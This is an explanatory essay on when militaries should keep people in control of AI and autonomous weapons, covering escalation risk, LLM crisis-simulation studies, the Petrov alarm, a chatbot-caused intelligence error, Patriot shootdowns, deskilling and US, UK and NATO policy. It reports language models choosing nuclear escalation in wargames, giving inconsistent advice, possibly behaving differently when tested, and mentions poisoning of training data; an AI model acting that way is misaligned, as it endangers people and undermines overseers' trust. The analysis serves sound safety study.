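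Software gives explicit numbers, but its settings can hide value choices. Suppose it labels anyone who is at least 90% likely to be a fighter as a target, and the force attacks everyone with that label. Among people exactly at the threshold, the force kills one civilian for every nine fighters, so the setting implies that killing a civilian is nine times as bad as letting a fighter go. A 95% threshold would imply that it is 19 times as bad. The commander should choose the threshold, because an engineer may have picked 90% for its test score without realising that it weighs civilian deaths against letting fighters go.

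Before an operation, a commander can write down most of these value judgments without considering a particular target, such as the maximum number of expected civilian deaths for attacking a mortar team and the maximum for attacking a headquarters. The easiest way to get around such a limit under pressure is to lower the estimate of deaths. If the limit is five and the estimates keep coming out at four, somebody should compare them with the actual deaths. The analysts who make the estimates also shouldn't work for the officer who wants the strike.

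## Whether the action could widen the conflict

A strike can hit the intended target, stay within the commander's limit on civilian deaths and still start a larger war. Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict, whether or not anyone intends it. Better aim can't rule out escalation, so the risk seems like a good reason to involve a person, though the choice of person matters. The operator who approves a strike may have no more information than the machine about how a foreign government will react.

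### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is deliberate when a government chooses it, for example by bombing a new city to force a surrender. It is inadvertent when a force means to take an action but not to escalate. For example, if a force destroys a radar to protect its aircraft, and the enemy also uses that radar to watch for nuclear missiles, the enemy may conclude that a nuclear attack is coming. Escalation is accidental when nobody in authority intended the action, as when an air-defense battery malfunctions and shoots down a neutral aircraft.

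A more accurate machine should cause fewer accidents. But greater accuracy would not have prevented the misunderstanding over the radar, because the machine hit the right target.

*Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) describes escalation as a process in which each side responds to the threshold it thinks the other has crossed. A side can cross a threshold by using a certain weapon, attacking a certain kind of target or spreading the fighting to a new area. Two attacks that would score the same on a test that counted only hits can therefore draw very different responses. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the loss. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia launched air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria.

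### How two fast systems can interact

*Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, discusses the fear of "flash wars", in which automated forces react to each other faster than people can follow. The name recalls the flash crash of 2010, when US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour.

Suppose two navies use software that answers the other side's last move with 20% more force. After ten moves, the level of force is about six times what it was at the start. This takes ten minutes if the moves are a minute apart, whereas moves a day apart would give the two governments ten days to talk. Neither navy planned a sixfold increase, even though each system measures the other's moves correctly and responds as its designers intended. Engineers who tested either system alone might never see the problem.

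Two systems programmed to match each other's force exactly may still escalate. If each overestimates the other's last move by 10%, the force grows to about 2.6 times its starting level in ten moves. A fixed ceiling on what the software may do without permission works better, because it doesn't depend on how the software estimates the opponent's actions.

An officer who always answered with 20% more force would reach the same level of force as a machine following that rule, but more slowly. The slower pace helps if someone uses the time to find out what the other side meant. The danger of a flash war is therefore mainly a reason to set ceilings on force, build in pauses, and have someone with the authority to negotiate during them.

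RAND, a US research organisation, ran a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) in which players had AI and autonomous systems in a conventional crisis. The speed of those systems led to inadvertent escalation. One exploratory game shows that this can happen, but not how often it would.

The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had in order to signal resolve, so an opponent could read taking people out of the loop as a threat. RAND concluded that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. That judgement was about the machines of 2020, and it gives no reason to prefer people once machines read signals better.

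### Losing a machine instead of a crew

Some uses of machines may make escalation less likely. Lin-Greenberg ran war games in which teams of national security professionals responded to an opponent shooting down a US military aircraft. Some teams learned that the aircraft was a drone and others that it had a crew, but the games were otherwise nearly identical, as Lin-Greenberg explained in War on the Rocks. Every team that lost a crewed aircraft proposed a retaliatory strike, and no team that lost a drone did, according to *The Remote Revolution*, Boston University's account of a talk by Lin-Greenberg. A survey experiment with military officers supported the result.

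Lin-Greenberg expected this because losing a drone causes less anger and puts less pressure on a government to weaken the enemy or protect its reputation. In June 2019 Iran shot down a US Navy drone worth $130 million. President Trump ordered strikes in response but cancelled them, and said it would have made "a big, big difference" if anyone had been on board.

In December 2016, a Chinese navy crew seized an uncrewed US underwater vehicle in the South China Sea while the survey ship USNS *Bowditch* was trying to recover it. The vehicle, which collected data such as water temperature and salinity, cost about $150,000. The United States protested, and China returned it within a week. The dispute was much more serious in April 2001, when a Chinese fighter collided with a crewed US surveillance aircraft near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11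 days.

The Chinese crew would probably not have tried to take a boat with American sailors in it. An owner can more readily accept losing a machine, which makes the machine a more tempting target. The owner may also send it on riskier missions. Boston University reported Lin-Greenberg's view that drones lead to more frequent but generally less intense confrontations.

Whether drones reduce the overall risk depends on how many hostile incidents they cause and how often those incidents lead to retaliation. Suppose crewed patrols cause ten incidents a year and 30% of them lead to retaliation, for a total of three retaliations a year. If only 5% of drone incidents lead to retaliation, drones result in fewer retaliations as long as they cause fewer than 60 incidents a year. Even then, they could increase the overall risk if those retaliations were more severe.

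RAND thought crewed aircraft might also deter better than uncrewed ones. Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019) reported that some players in Lin-Greenberg's games preferred to send a crewed bomber because it showed "skin in the game", and that many teams wanted to send both crewed and uncrewed aircraft. The article also raised the question of whether Chinese or Russian officers would react to a lost drone as these players did.

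These experiments test the effect of having people on board, but not the effect of letting machines decide, because people chose how to use the drones. If an autonomous drone shoots down a crewed jet, the other government has still lost a pilot. A force can therefore get most of the benefit by removing crews from its aircraft while people still decide when to fire.

### Language models in simulated crises

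Since 2024 researchers have also had language models play national leaders. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run invented nations that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. All five showed some initial escalation, and most occasionally took violent or nuclear action, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). Also in 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. The models were often more aggressive than the experts, and their choices changed with the scenario. Developers have since replaced all these models.

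*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had three newer language models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then chose what to actually do without seeing the other's choice. Their options ranged from complete surrender to full nuclear war.

Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the war games. No model chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when losing. After a nuclear threat or strike, the other side de-escalated only 25% of the time.

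GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline but won six out of eight with one. Testers who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought it restrained.

Payne also included accidents. Each nuclear-level action had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating further than the model had chosen, and only the side that took the action knew this was unintended. At 10%, ten such actions have a 65% chance of causing at least one accident. In one game GPT-5.2 chose nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and an accident turned them into full nuclear war. Accidents caused two of the three full nuclear wars, and Gemini chose the third deliberately. Even an accurate machine can therefore choose an action so close to full nuclear war that an accident would start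 one.

The game's scoring probably explains much of the aggression. Whichever side escalated more on a turn generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won. Payne also gave the leaders personalities, and one leader was fond of dramatic gestures. A model that escalated may have been playing the game well, so its behaviour is weak evidence of what it would advise a real government.

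In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put scenarios to eight models as single questions, with no score to win. (This is Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, not the law professor who wrote about Article 57.) The study repeated the questions five times for each model, varied the wording and the country the model advised, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, less than 2% of each model's answers recommended using nuclear weapons, while 8% to 22%, depending on the model, recommended a nuclear threat.

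These results are closer to Payne's than they look, because a game involves many decisions. Payne's two-player games averaged about 16 turns, or about 31 decisions. If each decision had a 1.9% chance of resulting in nuclear use, the highest rate Jensen and colleagues found for any model, about 45% of games would include it at least once. The scoring, the deadlines and the opponents' moves may account for much of the remaining gap to 95%.

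The models were also inconsistent, giving the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation questions. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once could therefore get a recommendation that might change if the same model were asked again. The models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Some of that difference may be reasonable, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

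### What simulated crises can show

Neither of the 2026 studies had human players, so neither shows that current models escalate more than people do. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) says its main aim is not to claim that models mirror human leaders or states. Models may also behave differently when tested, as the title of *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) suggests.

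Games with human players have limits too, since nobody in them risks dying or losing a country. The designers also decide some of what happens. In a crisis game described in *How AI could make wars go nuclear*, players acting as Chinese generals chose to stay in the loop when they used a new weapon, but it malfunctioned and fired on a US vessel anyway. The game could show how the players handled a malfunction, but not how likely one is.

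Simulations are most useful for finding conditions under which a system fails. A force could run its planning software through thousands of simulated crises, with and without deadlines, and reject any version that became reckless when it was losing. A version that passed could still be unsafe in a real crisis, because real opponents may do things that nobody simulated.

### Petrov and the false alarm of 1983

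In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that the alarm was false and did not report an attack. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected from clouds as missile launches.

Petrov knew that the system was new, that ground radar had not confirmed the launch, and that a real first strike would probably involve far more than five missiles. Software could use the same information. Suppose a system detects 99% of attacks, raises a false alarm one night in 1,000, and the chance of an attack on any night is one in 100,000. Then only about 1% of its alarms are real, and a well-designed program would take that into account. Petrov corrected one machine, but that doesn't show that a better machine would need the same correction. Another officer might have passed the alarm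 on.

Petrov's role is easier to defend as a veto. He could stop a false alarm from going further but couldn't launch anything. If enough Soviet weapons could survive a first strike, waiting for confirmation would do far less harm than answering an attack that had never happened, so the veto could be worth keeping even if the person was less accurate than the machine. A force can also give the machine a veto, so that a warning goes forward as an attack only if the person and the machine both classify it as one.

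### The Chinese ship

The CNN story *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) describes a more recent near miss. In the spring, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Armed personnel were preparing to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials looked more closely at the intelligence and stopped the operation.

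Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, relays how the mistake happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, whose familiar format made it look reliable.

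CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources, and its reporters couldn't find out what the ship was carrying. One source said the incident "almost started a war". That is a guess about how China would have reacted, and a boarding might have led only to a protest. But the risk was much greater than it would have been with a ship from a country without nuclear weapons.

People were involved throughout. An analyst asked the question, staff passed the report on, and the military organised the operation. Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. People also found the mistake, but only after the aircraft had taken off. Requiring a person to approve every boarding would have made no difference, because people were already making that decision.

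Petrov knew that the warning came from a new machine. Anyone who saw only the finished report on the ship would have had less reason to doubt it. A label saying that a chatbot had identified the cargo, with links to the original manifest, would have let readers check the identification. A rule could also have required a second analyst to examine the original data before anyone circulated a report that could lead to action against a nuclear-armed state.

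### Promises to keep people in control of nuclear weapons

In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The next month, the US Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires human action. By August 2026, according to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states had made some form of commitment to human control: the United States, Russia, China, the United Kingdom, France, India and Pakistan. Their list doesn't include Israel or North Korea.

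Governments have a reason to promise that a person must also decide on any launch, even if they expect machines to become more accurate. Neither side can inspect the other's software, so each must consider that the other's might contain an error. A sudden launch is less likely if a person must also decide, and an opponent who knows this has less reason to prepare one of its own. The benefit depends on what the opponent believes about the arrangement as well as on how often the person is right.

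One argument against the promise comes from experimental work by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which Payne mentions. It suggests that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they reduce human control. A government could try to deter an attack by making retaliation automatic. But it could not then call off the retaliation if the alarm turned out to be false, and the risk of one error causing a full nuclear war is too great.

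Other states have no easy way to verify these promises. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show whether an officer reads a warning before pressing a button. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* adds that nobody can yet verify whether an advanced model will make choices that lead to catastrophic escalation.

The agreement between Biden and Xi also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues point out that language models can still shape the assessments and options that leaders see. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States had gone further, promising to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The example of the Chinese ship shows why the information behind a decision matters, but also that having a person involved isn't enough. A useful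 promise would specify what that person must check and which original data they must see.

### Who can see the risk in advance

A junior operator who can see an aircraft's course and height usually doesn't know that two governments began secret talks that morning, and a diplomat who knows about the talks may not know about the aircraft. Perhaps nobody knows the opponent's thresholds for escalating, since governments sometimes keep them vague on purpose and don't always know how they will react.

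Asking operators to refer any action that "might cause escalation" would therefore produce a different answer from each operator. It is easier to have senior officers and political advisers prepare a list of warning signs that a junior operator, or software, can recognise. The list might look like this:

| Warning sign | Example | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|
| The target belongs to a state outside the fighting | Boarding a Chinese ship during a war with Iran | The government |
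| The target is linked to nuclear forces | Bombing a radar that also watches for nuclear missiles | The government |
| The action would spread the fighting to a new area | The first strike across a border | The government |
| The force would use a new kind of weapon | The first cyberattack on a power grid | The senior commander, with political advice |
| People would die where only machines had been lost | Shooting down a crewed aircraft after a series of drone losses | The senior commander |

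This list reserves human attention for a few actions. If ten of 1,000 proposed strikes show one of these signs, a senior staff can spend an hour on each. A person who had to approve all 1,000 at the pace of combat would soon have too little time to review each one properly. A ship under missile attack can't wait for its government, so leaders have to decide in advance what the crew may do in self-defence, and against whom.

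Referring a decision upwards doesn't correct a false report. If the analyst's report on the Chinese ship had gone straight to the president, the president would have read the same mistake. The check on the original data should therefore come before the referral. The list also has to change with the conflict. If peace talks are secret, the people who know about them have to update the list without revealing the talks to every operator.

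A machine might eventually forecast an opponent's reaction more accurately than diplomats can, and leaders should then use its forecasts. But this would be hard to show, because there have been few crises between nuclear powers and none has ended in nuclear use. In Payne's games, the models usually predicted their opponents fairly well, but made some of their worst mistakes when a deadline changed the opponent's behaviour. Gemini's output included a warning that GPT-5.2's empty threats might hide a real attack, but Gemini still predicted restraint just before GPT-5.2 attacked.

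Even with a perfect forecast, whether destroying a radar is worth a 2% risk of a wider war is a value judgement that belongs to a government. Leaders can also reduce that risk by calling the other side, explaining a mistake or offering a concession. A machine could draft the message, but the other side needs to hear it from someone who can commit the state. These are good reasons to involve a political leader, or a senior commander who speaks for one, even if they would be worse than the machine at choosing targets. These reasons don't apply to a lieutenant who approves strikes from a queue and has no contact with the other government.

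## Time pressure, repeated failure and the ability to return to manual work

A government can decide before a war who may order which attack, but once missiles are in the air, a ship's crew has seconds to respond. The criteria so far also mostly cover one action at a time, but a force runs the same system for months. Over those months, the system can repeat a mistake many times, and the people around it can lose the ability to do the work themselves. A planner therefore also needs to know whether a person has time to decide, how much harm a fault can do before somebody stops it, and whether people could take the task back.

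### Whether there is time for a person to decide

Suppose a missile flying at 300 metres a second comes over the horizon 25 km from a ship. It will hit in 83 seconds. If the ship needs 35 of those seconds to track the missile and get an interceptor to it, the crew has 48 seconds left to decide whether to fire. An officer who needs 20 seconds to judge each missile can judge two in that time, but would need two minutes to judge six that arrive together.

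Approving all six shots without looking would be a formality, so the choice is between letting the machine fire within preset limits and not firing at some of the missiles. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), Paul Scharre, who had worked on Pentagon policy for autonomous weapons, counted at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire without waiting for approval. He was much less convinced that machines need this freedom against people, because attackers on foot move slowly enough for somebody to authorise each shot.

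A force can measure how long a competent person needs to make a decision, but the average is the wrong basis for a time limit. If officers take 20 seconds on average but 45 seconds for one case in ten, a 25-second limit cuts them off in those slower cases, which are probably the hardest. People also need more time to improve on the machine's decision than to reach their own. Scharre notes that in chess games with only 30 to 60 seconds to move, a person adds nothing to the computer and may introduce errors. Scharre expected that as programs improved, people would need more and more time to contribute anything, until no amount of time would help.

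Time pressure can therefore rule a person out, but plenty of time is no reason to include one. The time available also depends on earlier decisions. If a radar aircraft spots the same missile 100 km away, the crew has almost five minutes and the officer can judge all six. Planners should check whether they can gain time this way before concluding that nobody can approve the shots.

### How much harm a fault can do before somebody stops it

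An error rate doesn't show how many mistakes a machine will make before anyone notices. Scharre calls the harm it could do in that time its damage potential. This depends on how dangerous each shot is, how fast the machine engages targets, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can reach, and how long people take to correct it. The number of wrong engagements is roughly

e × r × t,

where e is the share of decisions that are wrong, r is the number of engagements per hour, and t is the time in hours before somebody intervenes. Ammunition sets an upper limit.

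Suppose a machine makes 40 engagements an hour and people take 30 minutes to detect a problem. In that time, the machine makes one wrong engagement if 5% of its decisions are wrong, but 20 if a fault makes every decision wrong. If it carries only 12 missiles, the fault causes 12 wrong engagements.

A test can miss this difference. One machine might get a random 5% of its engagements wrong, while another is perfect in 19 half-hours out of 20 and wrong every time in the twentieth. Their average error rates are the same, but an alert supervisor is far more useful with the second machine. If it would make 20 mistakes in its bad half-hour, a supervisor who stops it after three minutes prevents 18 of them, whereas stopping the first machine early prevents about 19 correct engagements for every wrong one.

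A supervisor can notice that something has gone badly wrong without being good at judging individual targets. This is a defensible reason to give a person the power to stop a machine that makes better decisions than they do.

Scharre compares four weapons, two of them hypothetical, that could all use the same software to find enemy radars. If the software mistakes friendly radars for enemy ones, the consequences are very different:

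| Weapon | Likely result of the mistake |
|---|---|
| Homing missile that flies for about four and a half minutes | One wrong target, near where the crew aimed. The crew can stop firing. |
| Loitering munition that searches for more than two and a half hours | One wrong target, anywhere in a wide area. The crew may be unable to recall others already in the air. |
| Drone that asks for approval before each shot | At worst one wrong target before the controller catches on. |
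| Drone that fires without asking | One wrong target for each missile it carries. |

A compulsory pause, like the colonel's review after every ten strikes, gives some of the same protection. With a pause after every five engagements, the machine can make at most five mistakes in a row, however slowly people react. But if 20 real missiles are coming, a pause after five could let the other 15 through. A force could require the pause when only one sensor reports the attack, and lift it when a second, independent sensor confirms that the missiles exist.

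### Why copies fail together

On their first deployment to the Pacific, eight US F-22 fighters lost all their onboard computer systems as they crossed the International Date Line. Every aircraft had the same fault, which testers had missed. If ten copies of the machine in the earlier example share a fault that makes every decision wrong, they will make 200 wrong engagements in half an hour. Scharre argues that people offer some protection against this kind of shared failure, because thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake at the same moment.

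Software from two companies may fail on the same cases if both trained it on the same data, just as a machine and its checker may. Ghanem calculates the chance that both fail by multiplying their average error rates and adding the covariance, which measures how much they tend to fail on the same cases. Suppose two systems are each wrong 5% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, both are wrong in 0.25% of cases. But if all the errors fall in the dustiest 10% of cases, where each system is wrong half the time, both are wrong in 2.5% of cases, ten times as many.

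Ghanem also cites evidence that different language models make increasingly similar errors as they become more capable. If targeting software follows the same pattern, this reason for caution could become stronger as machines improve, while most other reasons for involving people weaken.

An enemy can cause a shared failure on purpose. It can break into the software, feed false data to the sensors, or learn how the machine behaves and set a trap. It may also be able to plant misleading examples in public data that developers use for training. If a certain pattern of paint makes one drone classify a friendly lorry as a missile launcher, it will probably work on every drone with the same software. The enemy can keep such a trick secret until a major attack, so a year of good results doesn't rule out this kind of failure.

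People who have trained together can share mistakes too. In an experiment Ghanem describes, different people independently wrote 27 programs to the same specification, and the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have by chance. Armies teach soldiers to react alike, so a force can't assume its operators will fail independently.

A force can limit the damage by running different systems side by side. Suppose it replaces five of its ten machines with a less accurate type that is wrong 7% of the time but doesn't share the fault. Wrong engagements rise from 10 to 12 in a normal half-hour but fall from 200 to about 107 in a half-hour with the fault. Units under human control could serve the same purpose, even if they are less accurate, but only if a second type of machine couldn't do it better.

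### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot is a US Army system that fires guided missiles at aircraft and ballistic missiles. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. According to Defense Science Board (2005), a report by Pentagon advisers, Patriot also engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none of those missiles did any damage.

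Two of the 11 engagements by US units therefore hit friendly aircraft. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who led a study of the human causes, called this 18% rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007). Friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the rate was also one shootdown for every 20,500 flights, which sounds very safe. But there were so many friendly aircraft to misidentify that even a tiny error rate was enough to produce both accidents.

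The software's history helps explain why it was a poor match for these conditions. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), Hawley recalls an engineer saying that the logic of Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works in much more crowded airspace. Over Iraq, there were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile it engaged. Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified what it tracked, but developers had not fully fixed the problem and instructors had not taught crews about it.

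In late March, the software classified a British Tornado as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The electronic system that should have identified the aircraft as friendly also failed. According to Scharre, a person still had to approve the shot and did so. The Army's investigators criticised a culture of "trusting the system without question" and training that relied on rote drills. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever its settings.

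Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until somebody made them ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers made ready, intending only to prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the interceptor looked for a missile that didn't exist and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead.

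Scharre credits people with preventing something much worse, because crews regained control after each accident. The first error might well have recurred, since a Patriot radar locked onto a US F-16 the day after the Tornado was lost. The F-16's pilot fired at the radar and destroyed it. The second accident shows that a force needs to rehearse restarting a system as well as stopping it. The commanders' precaution had turned an order to get ready into an order to fire, and the officer either didn't know this or forgot it under pressure.

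CNA's *AI and Autonomy in War* argues that common fears about autonomous weapons overstate the risk of civilian and friendly deaths, partly because militaries use weapons within a larger process. Patriot's record gives this argument mixed support. The process around the software included electronic identification and human approval, and it failed to save the Tornado, but it did keep the losses to one aircraft at a time.

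After the second shootdown, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask, so Hawley considered Patriot effectively unusable. By luck, there were no more ballistic missiles for it to intercept. The decision to hold fire would have looked much worse if a missile had hit a crowded base.

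The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control but accepted that a heavy missile attack would require a largely automatic design. No single setting suits both cases, so a person has to choose the mode in advance, as with a ship's guns, using information about the threat and the friendly aircraft nearby.

### Whether people can take the task back

When commanders suspend a faulty system or an enemy disables it, people may have to fall back on doing its work by hand, and they will usually get less done. For example, the captain who could properly check only 48 of 480 strike proposals in a shift would have to know which tenth matters most.

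People can't take over some tasks when a machine fails. No amount of practice will let an officer judge six missiles in 48 seconds, so the ship needs a second automatic system or has to stay out of range. A drone that loses contact with its controllers can't return the task to them either. Scharre describes three settings for such a drone, and commanders have to choose one before launch. A *fail-safe* drone attacks only targets that people have already approved. A *fail-dangerous* drone may also use limited lethal force to defend itself, and a *fail-deadly* drone may attack new targets it finds.

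When people could take over from a machine, they need to have kept the skill to do the work manually. Hawley warns that operators with less hands-on experience may lose basic proficiency, and that people outside the control loop notice trouble later and take longer to regain control. Patriot crews didn't stay in their jobs long enough to become fully proficient, and the Army had cut their training after the 1991 Gulf War. In later tests of new software, errors like those of 2003 still occurred, especially when events didn't follow the script. This is evidence that crews were unprepared, but it doesn't show how quickly people lose a skill, because many crew members may never have had it.

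Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, measured how well doctors performed bowel examinations without AI before and after their centres introduced it. The AI marks possible growths on the screen during the examination. The study covered 19 doctors at four Polish centres, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience and had each done more than 2,000 examinations. Working without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before the AI arrived and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after.

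The fall of six percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points, and the association remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But they didn't assign doctors to work with or without AI, so seasonal changes or other differences between the patients could explain part of the fall. They found no significant change in the number of advanced adenomas per examination. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other direct study of lost skill in its review of medical AI.

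Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built up over decades. Scientific American reports that the researchers suggested regular use of AI can leave doctors less motivated and less focused. If that is the cause, the doctors could still find adenomas but had stopped looking as hard, and practice without AI might not fix this. After the AI was introduced, the doctors still did about 47% of the examinations in the study without it, yet their unaided detection rate was lower than before. A force that reserves one task in ten for manual work shouldn't assume that this will be enough.

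### Live tasks or training

Giving people live tasks for practice reduces accuracy when the machine performs better. If people get a fraction h of tasks wrong and the machine gets a fraction m wrong, giving people n tasks adds an expected n(h − m) errors. For example, if people are wrong 5% of the time and the machine 2%, reserving 100 of 1,000 tasks for people adds an expected three errors.

Colonoscopy gives some idea of how much is lost when people work without AI. Budzyń and colleagues cite a combined analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. At that rate, about eight more patients would have undetected adenomas for every 100 examined without AI. *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection* compared 17,604 examinations and found a gap of only 2.2 points, or about two patients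 per 100.

The benefit of practice depends on how often the machine is unavailable. Suppose people without practice are wrong 15% of the time, people who train on a simulator 8%, and people who do 100 live tasks 5%. The table shows the total errors in 1,000 tasks.

| Tasks that arise while the machine is unavailable | No practice | Simulator | 100 live tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 20 | 23 |
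| 50 | 26.5 | 23 | 24.5 |
| 100 | 33 | 26 | 26 |
| 200 | 46 | 32 | 29 |

Practising on live work is better than no practice if the machine is unavailable for more than 30 tasks, but it is better than practising on the simulator only if the machine is unavailable for more than 100. The simulator also takes staff time, but the mistakes people make on it harm nobody.

Hawley objects that simulators are poor at recreating extreme situations, where skilled people matter most. This is a serious limit, but routine live tasks seldom include such situations either. Instructors can at least fill a simulator with difficult recorded cases and surprises, as the Defense Science Board recommended.

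People can also practise on live cases without deciding them. An analyst assesses a proposed target before seeing the machine's answer, and the force then acts on the machine's decision. This takes staff time but doesn't reduce accuracy, and the force learns how good its people still are. However, the analyst may take less care because their assessment doesn't affect the decision, and some skills, such as landing an aircraft, can only be practised by doing the task.

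The need for a fallback is therefore a strong reason to keep training people, but usually a weak reason to give them live decisions that machines make better. Live practice is easiest to justify where mistakes do little harm and are easy to correct. For example, staff might plan supply convoys by hand one day a week. For lethal strikes, the three extra errors in the example would mean three more wrong targets, which would be very hard to justify when a simulator or parallel assessment could provide most of the same practice.

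Training hours are easy to cut when the machine is working well, and the Army cut them for Patriot after 1991. A force can guard against this by switching the software off in regular exercises and counting the tasks people complete and the ones they get wrong. If a headquarters falls below a set standard, its commander should have to restore the training or plan operations assuming that the task will stop when the machine does.

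## Combining the criteria into a rule that forces can use

Most military tasks raise several of these questions at once. A strike on a gunman in a town is irreversible, hard to check and involves many value choices, and the staff may have five minutes to decide. Jamming a radio near a border is easy to stop but could provoke the neighbouring state. A planner has to turn these mixed answers into one decision about what people do and what machines do, and ideally a second planner with the same facts would reach the same decision.

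### What the official rules specify

The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Testers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it, and that it completes its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. A weapon that can't do so must stop the attack or ask the operator before continuing. Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The directive exempts two groups from this approval: supervised weapons that defend ships and bases against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

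The directive therefore takes account of time pressure, failure and, to some extent, how severe the effects are. It leaves value choices and the risk of escalation largely to the people who apply it, and it doesn't clearly define "appropriate". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), US officials have said that the right level of judgement can differ between weapons, types of warfare and even functions of one weapon, and that it doesn't require manual control. The 2023 revision added a full-page flowchart, which experts found helpful, according to Breaking Defense. But officials use the flowchart to work out whether a weapon needs senior review, so it doesn't help a commander who already has the weapon and must decide which targets it may select.

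On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the policy had never had a fixed revision cycle before. The update must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). It is also meant to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" (quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego). The deadline fell in early September, but the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

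A Senate committee has tried to define "appropriate" more precisely. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the committee's draft defence bill, approved on 10 June, would require that people can supervise a system, intervene, end an attack and take manual control. The system would also have to give its controllers enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets. These conditions cover responsibility, checking and failure. The only decision the draft reserves entirely for people is whether to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

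British policy relies on a similarly flexible phrase. In *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the UK Ministry of Defence opposed weapons that operate without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry did not mean that a person must supervise every shot, since a ship may have to fire on hypersonic missiles faster than a person can react. JSP 936 (2024), the ministry's internal directive on dependable AI, also requires project teams to assess and record ethical risks throughout a system's life, and makes senior officers answerable for responsible use. The teams and commanders still have to work out what each context requires.

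Australia told other governments in 2019 that it relies on a "system of control", with safeguards at every stage from design and legal review to training, rules of engagement and review after a mission. This approach covers early decisions, which can matter more than the last one, but it also spreads control over so many people that none of them may feel they made the decision. NATO members adopted six principles in 2021: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and reducing bias. Governability includes being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The principles are not ranked, so a planner whose most reliable system is also the hardest to explain must decide whether reliability or explainability matters more.

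### The Geneva texts

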